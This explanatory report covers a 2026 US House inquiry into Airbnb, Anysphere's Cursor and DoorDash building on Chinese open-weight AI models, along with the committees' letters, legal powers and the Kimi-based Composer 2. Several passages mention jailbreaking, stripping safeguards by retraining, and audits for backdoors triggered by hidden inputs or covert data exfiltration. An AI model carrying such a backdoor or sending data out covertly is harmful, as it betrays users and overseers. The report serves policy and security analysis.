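# The 2026 US House inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese AI models

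## What the inquiry is about and how it unfolded

In 2026 two Republican-chaired committees of the US House of Representatives investigated why American companies were building products on artificial intelligence (AI) models from China, and what risks this posed. They looked closely at three companies: the short-term rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery platform DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding platform Cursor. The inquiry opened on April 29 and produced a joint report on November 20. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned in the report that Chinese models were spreading through the American economy much as equipment from the Chinese telecom maker Huawei once had, because they were cheap and worked well enough, and that they would be just as hard to remove.

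The committees announced the inquiry on April 29, 2026. It widened in July, and a CNBC report on July 8 made it widely known.

A "Chinese model" is an AI model developed by a company based in the People's Republic of China, wherever the model runs. For example, the Chinese models that Airbnb uses run on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

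### Open weights, and three ways to run a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to a user. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, adapt and run it. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the main barrier is computing power. This applies equally to a travel company and to someone planning a cyberattack.

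The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which come with their code and training data as well as their weights. A company with only the weights can test the model freely, but it can't look up what the developer trained it on. Much of the committees' questioning was therefore about provenance, the record of who made a model, from which base model and with what data.

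A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copies, and users can get around its safeguards by training it further or by writing prompts that trick it into ignoring its rules ("jailbreaking"). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy for open-weight models, treats these two facts as the core of the problem. The select committee went further in a press release, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), writing that open-weight models "lack guardrails." That is too sweeping, because many do have guardrails, although anyone who holds the weights can remove them.

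How a company runs the model determines where its data goes. Suppose a hotel chain wants a chatbot to answer guests' questions and picks Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It can run Qwen in three ways.

- **API access.** The chain sends each guest's message over the internet to Alibaba's servers, through what programmers call an application programming interface, and gets an answer back. The message has left the chain's systems, and a company subject to Chinese law has processed it.
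- **Self-hosting.** The chain downloads Qwen's weights and runs them on servers that it owns or rents. Answering a guest does not require sending anything to Alibaba.
- **An inference provider.** The chain pays another company that already runs Qwen on its own servers. Guests' messages go to that company, which may well be American, rather than to Alibaba.

The committees knew that these arrangements differ. In their April 29, 2026 letter to Airbnb, the chairmen asked which of the three the company used for each Chinese model it had deployed or was testing. They applied their data-exposure argument only to API access, writing that a single prompt may reveal very little but that fragments add up. In a letter to Anysphere dated the same day, they requested, among other things, the company's communications with Fireworks AI, an American inference provider, about hosting a Chinese model.

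Moving a model onto American servers changes where the data goes but not the model's weights. The chairmen made this point in their July 31, 2026 letter to DoorDash, writing that a company's control over its own servers may reduce some data risks but does not settle how the developer obtained the model's abilities or how the model will behave once it has access to source code and other sensitive material.

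### Fine-tuning and distillation

Few companies use an open-weight model unchanged. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own data, makes the model better suited to a particular job. Airbnb uses a fine-tuned model to summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to the November report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Training a model from scratch for such a narrow task would make little sense.

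Adaptation can go much further. Anysphere took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, trained it further, and released the result under its own name, Composer 2. The product's name gave customers no hint that the base model was Chinese. The committees are worried about tracing because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and nothing in the process forces anyone to pass on the original name.

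Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer might send a strong model many thousands of programming problems, save the worked answers, and train a smaller model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, so a rival can distill a company's models even if the company keeps their weights secret.

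The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), described distillation as potentially legitimate but objected to doing it through fraudulent accounts, through proxy networks that hide the user's location, or against the model owner's terms of service. The committees' main example came from American AI developers, which reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges out of American systems through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers are well placed to count the traffic on their own servers, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

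### The committees and the Chinese developers

Andrew Garbarino, a Republican from New York, chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, which oversees government activity on homeland security, including cybersecurity. John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the Select Committee on China. Under House Resolution 5, the select committee is responsible for investigating economic, technological, security and ideological threats from the party.

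Only the two Republican chairmen signed the letters. The senior Democrats on their committees, Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna, received copies, and the letters direct the companies' questions to the majority's staff. The inquiry is therefore more accurately described as an investigation by the two chairmen, backed by their committees' powers, than as one by the House.

Moolenaar and Garbarino initially stressed somewhat different dangers. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar spoke of hidden vulnerabilities and of customer data that Chinese companies could hand to their government, while Garbarino focused on distillation and long-term dependence. Dependence had become more prominent by November, when the joint report opened with it.

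The April announcement named four Chinese developers, and a fifth became important later:

- **DeepSeek** drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a capable open-weight model that works through problems step by step. Much of the published security testing that the committees cite concerns its models.
- **Alibaba** makes Qwen and is also an investor in Moonshot AI. The US Department of War put it on a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.
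- **Moonshot AI** makes the Kimi models, which both Anysphere and DoorDash have used.
- **MiniMax** figures in the inquiry mainly as one of the three companies that American developers accused of distillation.
- **Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, was only one name among several in the April letters. In the November foreword it has a far larger part, because of its newest model's hacking ability. It is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that face export restrictions.

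Five companies are a small part of the field. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that a wide range of organizations drives open-weight development in China, and that they have concentrated on efficient models that others can easily adapt and deploy. These qualities are much of the models' appeal to American engineers on a budget.

### From the first hearings to the November report

The Homeland Security Committee traces the inquiry's background to a hearing on December 17, 2025, where two subcommittees heard from Anthropic, Google and others about AI, quantum computing and cloud services. The concern then was Chinese hackers using an American model, after Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its AI for a largely autonomous cyberattack. American companies' use of Chinese models became a prominent concern only in the following months, although Garbarino and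 Moolenaar had already joined other Republicans that December in urging the Department of War to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company.

The second hearing, on March 17, 2026, came much closer to the inquiry's subject. Its title named DeepSeek and the Chinese robot maker Unitree, and Representative Vince Fong accused DeepSeek in his opening statement of training on the outputs of American models. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, said the lesson from the market success of Chinese drones was "don't wait until the problem is upon us." The House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026) collects these remarks. The witnesses knew the industry well, but several spoke for American firms that would gain from limits on Chinese competitors.

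Anysphere released Composer 2 two days after the hearing, and within hours an outside developer discovered that it was built on Kimi. In a memorandum issued on April 23, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described Chinese distillation as a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. On April 29, the two chairmen announced their joint investigation and wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere, asking for documents by May 13 and briefings by May 20.

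The press knew about it that same day. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, had the story for Semafor shortly after noon, and Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) covered it too. (A footnote in the later letter to DoorDash dates the first two letters April 28. The letters themselves carry the date of April 29.)

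The inquiry drew much wider attention after a CNBC report of July 8, which other outlets relayed within hours, including Engadget in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026). The committees had launched their investigation earlier in the year, as Bordoloi (2026) noted on July 14 in *US Lawmakers Scrutinize Growing Adoption of Chinese AI Models by Enterprises*, and the April letters had asked for information. A headline like Engadget's could easily have led readers to think instead that the inquiry was new and that a ban was in the making.

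Two days before the CNBC report, a co-founder of DoorDash had written on X that the company's code review system used a Kimi model for its easier work. On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. The chairmen sent their letter to DoorDash on July 31. The House Homeland Security Committee announced it in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), a title that presents the letter as part of an existing investigation.

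In July the chairmen extended the inquiry to a third company, DoorDash. They had told Airbnb in April that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state." By July, after several conversations, they acknowledged to DoorDash that businesses had practical reasons for choosing these models. They were also asking a broader question, whether the United States had an adequate open-weight strategy of its own.

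It is harder to tell how far their aims had shifted, because there are two versions of the sentence that sets them out. The letter DoorDash received says federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. The select committee's press release of the same day quotes the sentence as saying that policy should "reduce" that reliance by strengthening the alternatives. Only the press release makes lower reliance a goal, since policy could scrutinize companies' use of Chinese models without trying to change it.

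The committees released their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, puts it at about 50 pages with 12 recommendations, including limits on Chinese models in federal contract work. The committees drew on company documents and briefings, classified briefings, and closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. They also attached a classified annex that the public cannot check. They fairly described their three companies as illustrative rather than exhaustive, so these cases cannot show how widely Chinese models are used nationally.

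### What a House inquiry can and cannot do

A House committee can request documents, hold hearings, publish its findings and recommend changes in the law. It can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands, but the chairmen's letter to DoorDash was only a request. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026) explains that the letter by itself compelled neither documents nor attendance. DoorDash said it would engage with the committees anyway. A company that refuses such a request risks a subpoena and bad publicity.

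A committee cannot ban a product. A ban requires either a law, which both chambers must pass and the president must normally sign, or action by an executive agency under powers Congress has already granted. Some government agencies have barred DeepSeek from their own systems, but Tolomia (2026) reported in *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash* that no general prohibition stopped American companies from using Chinese models when the inquiry reached DoorDash. Alibaba's place on the military-company list does not forbid private firms from using its models or Moonshot's. The chairmen conceded this about Moonshot's models in their letter.

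The precedent Garbarino and Moolenaar favor shows how little a committee's warning may achieve. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from two Chinese makers, Huawei and ZTE, posed a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept ordering it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress eventually paid $5 billion to have it removed and replaced. The two congressmen rightly present this as a case of the government acting too late, but the carriers already had the committee's warning, and no law required them to follow it.

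## What the committees asked the companies to hand over

A remark by Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, drew the committees' attention to the company. He told Bloomberg in October 2025 that Airbnb relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap." Six months later the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) quoted those words in a five-page letter to him. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, described three dangers they saw in Chinese models (censorship, weak safeguards and data exposure) and then made eight numbered requests.

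### The eight requests to Airbnb

The chairmen asked Airbnb for:

1. An inventory of every Chinese model that Airbnb or a subsidiary had deployed, tested, piloted or was evaluating, with the version, the developer, the job it did and how Airbnb accessed it. The letter mentions only customer service, so this list would show whether Chinese models had reached other parts of the business. The version matters because a test result for one release may not hold for the next.
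2. Any independent security evaluation of the weights before deployment, with the results. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so a company mostly has to learn what a model will do by testing it. The answer would show whether Airbnb had done that or had relied on other people's tests.
3. A technical description of every path by which customer data, source code or employee communications traveled to a model provider's servers. Airbnb was to name each company in the chain, its country of incorporation, the location of its servers and whether it was subject to Chinese law. This request could most directly confirm or refute the fear that guests' messages end up in China. However, it covers only models accessed through an API. A company that ran Qwen on its own servers could truthfully answer that it had nothing to describe.
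4. Internal comparisons of Chinese and other models, including memos and board presentations, on anything from cost and speed to legal risk. These papers would show how much cheaper Qwen really was, and whether anyone senior had weighed the saving against security.
5. Assessments of where each model's training data came from, including whether the developer had distilled American models. Only the developer knows for certain what went into the training, so Airbnb could hardly settle the question. It could show whether it had asked.
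6. Evaluations of supply-chain risk, particularly any audit for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a specific input sets off), tampered weights, concealed ways of sending data out, or safeguards that someone had weakened on purpose. If Airbnb had done no audit, the chairmen wanted to know whether staff had discussed skipping it, and they wanted those messages too.
7. All communications with Chinese model providers or their intermediaries about licensing, hosting, data retention and commercial terms. Anyone can download open weights without ever contacting the developer, so Airbnb might have had nothing to hand over. A thick file would point to a business relationship.
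8. The volume of customer data that Chinese models had handled since Airbnb first used one, broken down by model, type of data and month. The chairmen counted data "transmitted to or processed by" these models, so the total would include messages that never left American servers. A large number would measure how much Airbnb relied on Chinese models. It would not be evidence of a leak.

The documents were due on May 13, two weeks after the date of the letter, and the chairmen wanted Airbnb's staff to brief them in person by May 20. They also told the company to preserve all paper and electronic records on the subject from the moment the letter arrived.

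Two weeks is a short time to gather this much material. The chairmen asked for "documents sufficient to" answer their questions about the inventory and the data volumes, so a single accurate spreadsheet might be enough. But requests four to seven begin with "all," which, taken literally, would require a company to search the email and chat messages of everyone who had a say in choosing the model.

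Half of the requests (the second, fourth, fifth and sixth) concern what Airbnb had checked or discussed. Answers to these with little detail would suggest that Airbnb hadn't been careful enough, but they wouldn't show that anything was wrong with Qwen.

### A longer letter for Anysphere

On the same day, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) sent a seven-page letter to Michael Truell, Anysphere's chief executive. It contains six numbered requests, divided into fifteen lettered parts. The deadlines and the instruction to preserve records were the same.

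The two April letters differ most on disclosure. Chesky had talked openly about Qwen, but Anysphere had launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi as its base, which co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss." The chairmen therefore asked for all communications among Anysphere's officers, directors, employees and board members about whether and when to tell customers, investors or regulators. This may be the most revealing request in either letter, because the messages could show whether Anysphere left Kimi out deliberately. The chairmen also asked what Anysphere was doing or planned to do to tell customers in real time which model was processing their data and which country the model came from.

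A coding tool also handles different material from a customer service chatbot. Cursor may take in the code a programmer is writing, the surrounding files and an index of the wider codebase. The chairmen pointed out that this could include login controls, cryptography and fixes for security holes. They said Cursor had more than a million daily users and that more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it.

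The committees' data request to Anysphere was wider than the one to Airbnb. It covered the full life cycle of user data across Cursor's AI coding products, whichever model handled the data, so Anysphere could not answer, as Airbnb could, that a model on American servers fell outside the request. The committees also asked for Anysphere's contracts with every inference provider, cloud host and subcontractor that could see customers' code, including any clause that let those companies keep the code or train on it.

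Government work came up only in this letter. Anysphere's public materials mentioned a common commercial security certification, but the chairmen found nothing in them about FedRAMP authorization, the federal government's approval for cloud services, or compliance with the rules for sensitive defense and export-controlled data. They asked Anysphere to determine whether customers might be using Cursor in settings where these requirements apply, and to say what it had told customers about the product's limits.

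The first request went well beyond Composer 2. It covered any direct or indirect relationship, even a single financial transaction, with any company that was based in China or that a Chinese company owned, controlled or materially funded. The chairmen's examples included ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which the letter doesn't mention elsewhere.

The chairmen opened their letter to Anysphere with a long account of how Moonshot and two other developers had distilled American models, but none of its six requests mentions distillation. They did ask Airbnb about distillation, though its known supplier, Alibaba, was not one of the three companies accused in February. Anysphere, which had built on a Moonshot model, got only a general request for assessments of legal, security and supply-chain risk, which might have turned up some of the same documents.

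### DoorDash and its co-founder's post

DoorDash, the third company, had also publicized its use of a Chinese model. Co-founder Andy Fang wrote in a July 6 post that the company used Kimi K2.6 for easier code reviews and Anthropic's Fable 5 for harder ones, ComplexDiscovery reported. DoorDash added from its research account that this pairing had beaten its existing setup of two other Anthropic models on DashBench, its internal coding test, at lower cost.

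Twenty-five days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited both posts in a letter to Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive. In response to the boast about DashBench, the chairmen asked how the test worked, how American models had scored on it, and whether DoorDash had checked for contamination, which occurs when test problems leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. They also asked whether anyone had evaluated security separately from coding performance and cost.

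The chairmen learned about Airbnb's use from an interview, Anysphere's from an outside developer's investigation, and DoorDash's from a post on X. A company that used Chinese models and kept quiet about it was less likely to receive a letter. This gives companies a reason to stay quiet, although the inquiry is meant to get them to disclose more.

The letter to DoorDash contained seven requests, with documents due on August 14 and a briefing by August 21. It was the most technically precise of the three letters. DoorDash's inventory had to cover every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 1, 2025, including any it had rejected. For each model, DoorDash had to say where it got the files and, where applicable, provide the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file.

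The chairmen also listed the kinds of security tests they meant, including tests for insecure code, behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, and misuse of the tools a model can operate. If DoorDash had not run a test, it could answer that the test did not apply, or that it had relied on someone else's results, accepted the remaining risk, or dealt with the risk in another way. A sensible company might give any of these answers. In April, the chairmen had simply asked Anysphere to give its reasons if it had done no assessment.

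Other requests were new. The chairmen wanted monthly usage and cost figures, DoorDash's rules for approving outside models, and any plan for replacing a Chinese model if sanctions or a serious flaw made it unusable. They asked when DoorDash had first heard the allegations against Moonshot, whether it had reconsidered Kimi after the White House accusation of July 22, and who was responsible for deciding whether to keep using it. In April they had asked only for "appropriate personnel" to attend a briefing, but now they specified who should come, including the staff responsible for procurement and for legal or compliance review.

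| What the chairmen asked for | Airbnb | Anysphere | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of Chinese models | Yes | No | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Security tests of Chinese models | Yes | Yes | Yes, by type of test |
| Comparisons with other models | Yes | Yes | Yes, through DashBench |
| Paths that user data takes | API access only | All Cursor AI coding products | No |
| Volume of customer data | Yes | No | No |
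| Communications with Chinese developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assessments of distillation | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Plan for replacing the model | No | No | Yes |

By July the chairmen had stopped asking some of the questions most closely tied to data reaching China. They concentrated on where DoorDash's model came from, how well the company had tested it and whether the company could do without it, all of which matter even when a model runs entirely on American servers. They did not ask DoorDash to trace where its data went, count customer records or hand over its correspondence with Moonshot.

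### The authority behind the letters

All three letters end by citing the same legal basis. The chairmen cited House Rules X and XI, which give the Homeland Security Committee oversight of "all Government activities relating to homeland security." Airbnb's chatbot is not a government activity, so this is an indirect basis for questioning the company. The select committee's mandate under House Resolution 5 fits the subject better.

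That mandate dated from January 2025. Before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025), the House had told the select committee to investigate the Chinese Communist Party's "progress" and its competition with the United States, rather than to recommend policies for countering the party's threats. The committee has no legislative authority, so other committees must take up any bill it proposes. The select committee had to report its findings by December 31, 2026, which may help explain the short deadlines.

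A company can rarely avoid an inquiry by arguing that it falls outside the committee's stated remit. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* (2025), a guide by a law firm that defends companies in such inquiries, describes Congress's power to investigate as being as broad as its power to legislate. An investigation needs a legislative purpose, but that includes gathering facts for possible laws and informing the public about how government works. The chairmen wrote to DoorDash that they wanted to establish "the factual record" for a federal approach, which fits that purpose.

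The April letters, like the one to DoorDash, were requests rather than subpoenas, so the companies could legally decline to answer. Gibson Dunn warns that answering voluntarily still carries legal risk. Lying to congressional staff can be a felony even when nobody is under oath, and the Justice Department can bring charges over obstruction or the destruction of evidence. The chairmen's instruction to keep records was polite ("please preserve"), but a company that deleted its messages after reading it would run a serious legal risk.

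The chairmen could have issued subpoenas without a vote. House committees may delegate the subpoena power to their chairs, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) reproduces the rule by which the Homeland Security Committee did so. Garbarino must notify the committee's senior Democrat before he issues a subpoena and, where practicable, consult him at least 24 hours ahead, but he doesn't need the Democrat's consent. Moolenaar has even more freedom, because the only sentence about subpoenas in the House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* gives the power to the chair.

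Enforcing a subpoena would be slower. Only the full House can authorize it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House can refer a company that defies a subpoena for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and often declines. The House can also try to sue, although Gibson Dunn notes that an appeals court left unresolved whether it may do so without a specific statute. Each chamber also has the power to hold its own trial and punish offenders, but neither has used it since 1935. The threat behind the letters was real, but a determined company could have held out for a long time.

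### What the Democrats said

The two senior Democrats who received copies, Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna, had little formal control over the inquiry. Minority members can ask companies for information, but they can't open an official committee investigation or issue a subpoena.

Both men took the threat from China seriously and directed much of their criticism at the Trump administration. At the March hearing on DeepSeek, Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, agreed that China had a "notorious track record" of stealing intellectual property. He then faulted the president for allowing the sale of powerful AI chips to China and driving out a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks.

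Thompson discussed the agency again in June, five weeks after the first letters went out. In another *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2026), he thanked the witnesses from outside government but argued that proper oversight meant questioning executive branch officials, and asked for hearings with them soon. He didn't mention the inquiry into Airbnb and Anysphere.

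Khanna showed more interest in the models themselves. Two weeks before the April letters, at a select committee hearing, he asked three experts whether distillation was the most significant way for China to acquire advanced AI illicitly. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it "a major issue" but gave similar weight to access to computing power. Khanna also asked whether Congress should strengthen the Commerce Department's AI institute. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, suggested a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year.

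That institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body within the standards agency NIST. The chairmen had relied on its tests of DeepSeek in their letter to Airbnb. On August 13, two weeks after the DoorDash letter, Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, lists his questions, including whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for these problems at all. He again did not mention the three companies.

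The Democrats were asking what the government should be doing, while the chairmen asked what private companies had done. The two concerns are related. Airbnb can test Qwen for its own purposes, but it cannot easily judge what a Chinese developer did in training, and if CAISI publishes less, every company has less information to rely on. The parties had not disagreed about the underlying danger. In July, members of both committees took part in a bipartisan war game about China obtaining AI with advanced hacking abilities, the House Homeland Security Committee announced.

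### A softer tone, and two versions of one sentence

The chairmen's April letters were accusatory. In a statement that the House Select Committee on China published with the letters, Moolenaar said that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day." That was an exaggeration for a chatbot that handles holiday bookings, but less of one for a coding tool used by half of America's largest companies. The chairmen warned Chesky that American developers might be "unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls."

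The chairmen were much more careful in their July letter than in April, when they had treated Qwen as sharing DeepSeek's weaknesses because the same Chinese censorship rules applied to both. In July they acknowledged why businesses chose Chinese models. They also conceded that even if Moonshot had distilled American models without permission, this alone would not show that any particular model contained malicious code or compromised weights.

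The committees attributed the change to what the investigation had shown them. They also seem to have been following a debate in the industry. Their footnotes cite two Politico stories from the preceding ten days, one about startup founders urging President Trump not to shut off Chinese open-weight AI and the other about large technology companies defending open-weight models. It is unclear how much this lobbying influenced the committees. The letter to DoorDash was politer, but complying with it would take no less work.

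The select committee changed its public tone less than its partner, the House Homeland Security Committee, which described the talks with Airbnb and Anysphere as "productive." The select committee called them only "discussions" and subtitled its announcement "A Recipe for Risk."

The two announcements also give different wordings for the letter's central sentence, which is about companies' reliance on Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee correctly quoted the word "scrutinize," but the House Select Committee on China printed "reduce" in its place. The select committee may have copied an earlier draft.

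The two versions differ in more than the verb. Supporting American models is separate from monitoring the companies in the letter, while in the select committee's version it is the way to reduce their reliance on Chinese models. The select committee's version has a stricter policy goal but is arguably easier on the companies, because it would win them over with a better product and doesn't mention scrutinizing them.

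The "reduce" wording also fits poorly with the next sentence in both versions, in which the chairmen say the investigation is meant to establish the facts needed to inform policy. If the chairmen had already decided that reliance should fall, they had reached part of their conclusion before establishing those facts. The letter, which is the text DoorDash had to answer, leaves open whether reliance should fall. Press readers could easily have come away with the other version, because *American company faces China AI scrutiny* (2026), from the news agency IANS, printed the "reduce" wording the next day as a quotation from the letter.

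## How Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash use Chinese models

All three companies gave the committees documents and briefed committee staff, IANS reported, and the committees used this material in their November report. The report quantified Airbnb's use of Chinese models and showed that DoorDash's use went far beyond what its co-founder had posted about. Its section on Anysphere, which makes Cursor, relied on the company's technical report and press coverage, according to Bot Mutiny, so most of that information was already public.

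### Airbnb: an assistant and a summarizer

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen in customer support. One version powers an AI assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Each day, another writes about 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls.

The summarizer is therefore the more heavily used of the two, though customers have little reason to know it exists. If a host phones about a broken window and speaks only to a human agent, Qwen could still process a record of the call afterwards.

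These figures count exchanges and summaries, not people, and one guest can generate several of each. Brian Chesky said in October 2025 that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The daily volumes are consistent with that, but without a total for all of Airbnb's support work, nobody outside the company can tell what share depends on Qwen.

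Both versions run on the infrastructure of US-based service providers. Airbnb may rent and control the servers itself, or an inference provider may run the models for it. Alibaba does not operate the models in either case.

### How an outsider found Kimi inside Composer 2

When Anysphere launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, it credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run." Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, did not mention whose model Anysphere had continued to train. Attentive readers might have wondered about the word "continued," but most customers would have assumed that Anysphere had built the whole model.

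A developer who goes by Fynn on X identified the model within hours. Cursor runs on the programmer's computer and sends requests to a model on a server. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that sits between the two and shows what passes through, and found that the model's internal name in an outgoing request included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast." The first part stands for Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

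Fynn wrote "At least rename the model ID" in a post that drew 2.6 million views. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* covers the episode in detail. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Fynn thought the lack of a block in Composer 2 was probably an oversight. Anysphere soon added one. If it had done so before the launch, customers might have waited much longer to learn where the model came from, and the committees might have had no reason to write to the company.

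Lee Robinson, Anysphere's vice president of developer education, confirmed the link to Kimi within hours. In a March 20 post, which Dataconomy reproduced, he added that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Anysphere's own training. The company said it would name the base model next time. It later published a full account of the training, in which it identified Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

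It is still unclear why Anysphere kept quiet. VentureBeat pointed out that investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion on the premise that it did serious AI research, and that a Chinese base model was a sensitive subject with corporate and government customers. Either could have been a motive. The internal messages that the chairmen requested in April could settle the question, but published accounts of the report include nothing from them.

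Moonshot's license lets anyone use Kimi K2.5 commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on its interface. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2," and cozypet objected to this in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Robinson replied that Cursor was following the license.

Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and described the use of Kimi through Fireworks AI as part of "an authorized commercial partnership." It did not say whether that partnership waived the naming requirement. If it did not, Anysphere may have breached a license term, but that would be a matter between the two companies.

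### What Anysphere added to Kimi

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two stages of further training on top of Kimi K2.5, so Fynn's first description of Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" understated the work.

In the first stage, the team continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. In the second, it used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each coding task several times in an environment that imitated real Cursor sessions. The team scored the results and adjusted the weights to make better attempts more likely. This stage changed all of the model's roughly one trillion weights.

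The effect depends heavily on the test. CursorBench is Anysphere's own set of tasks, drawn from its engineers' work. The other two are public tests of programming ability. Kimi has two scores on each public test because Anysphere's measurements differ from the published results.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Anysphere | Kimi K2.5, published score | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
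| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, the extra training turned a mediocre model into one that beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 barely beat Kimi's published score. Anysphere argued that public tests are a poor guide to real programming work, partly because their answers leak into training data. That is a fair complaint, but CursorBench is private, and outsiders cannot easily check a test that the same company writes, trains toward and grades. Terminal-Bench is better evidence that the extra training improved the model, because Composer 2 beat even Kimi's published score there by nearly 11 points.

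Robinson's one-quarter figure implies that Anysphere used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base, but more computing power doesn't necessarily mean that less of Kimi's behavior survived. The chairmen made the opposite simplification in a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, writing that adapted models carry "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. Composer 2 clearly behaves differently from Kimi when it writes code, but coding scores can't show whether it also kept any unwanted habits.

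The team also published results for three open-weight Chinese models it considered as the base, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Kimi did best on a quiz of coding knowledge, with 83.2 percent against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model keeps track of edits to a file and how well it predicts Anysphere's own code. The team chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

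The team did not list security among its criteria. A paper about training methods might leave out security checks even if someone had done them, so the omission is weak evidence of neglect. But it shows why the chairmen wanted to see the internal assessments.

Despite the embarrassment, Anysphere also built its next version, Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Robinson had said in March that the company would eventually pretrain its own model from scratch, which would remove the need for another developer's base model.

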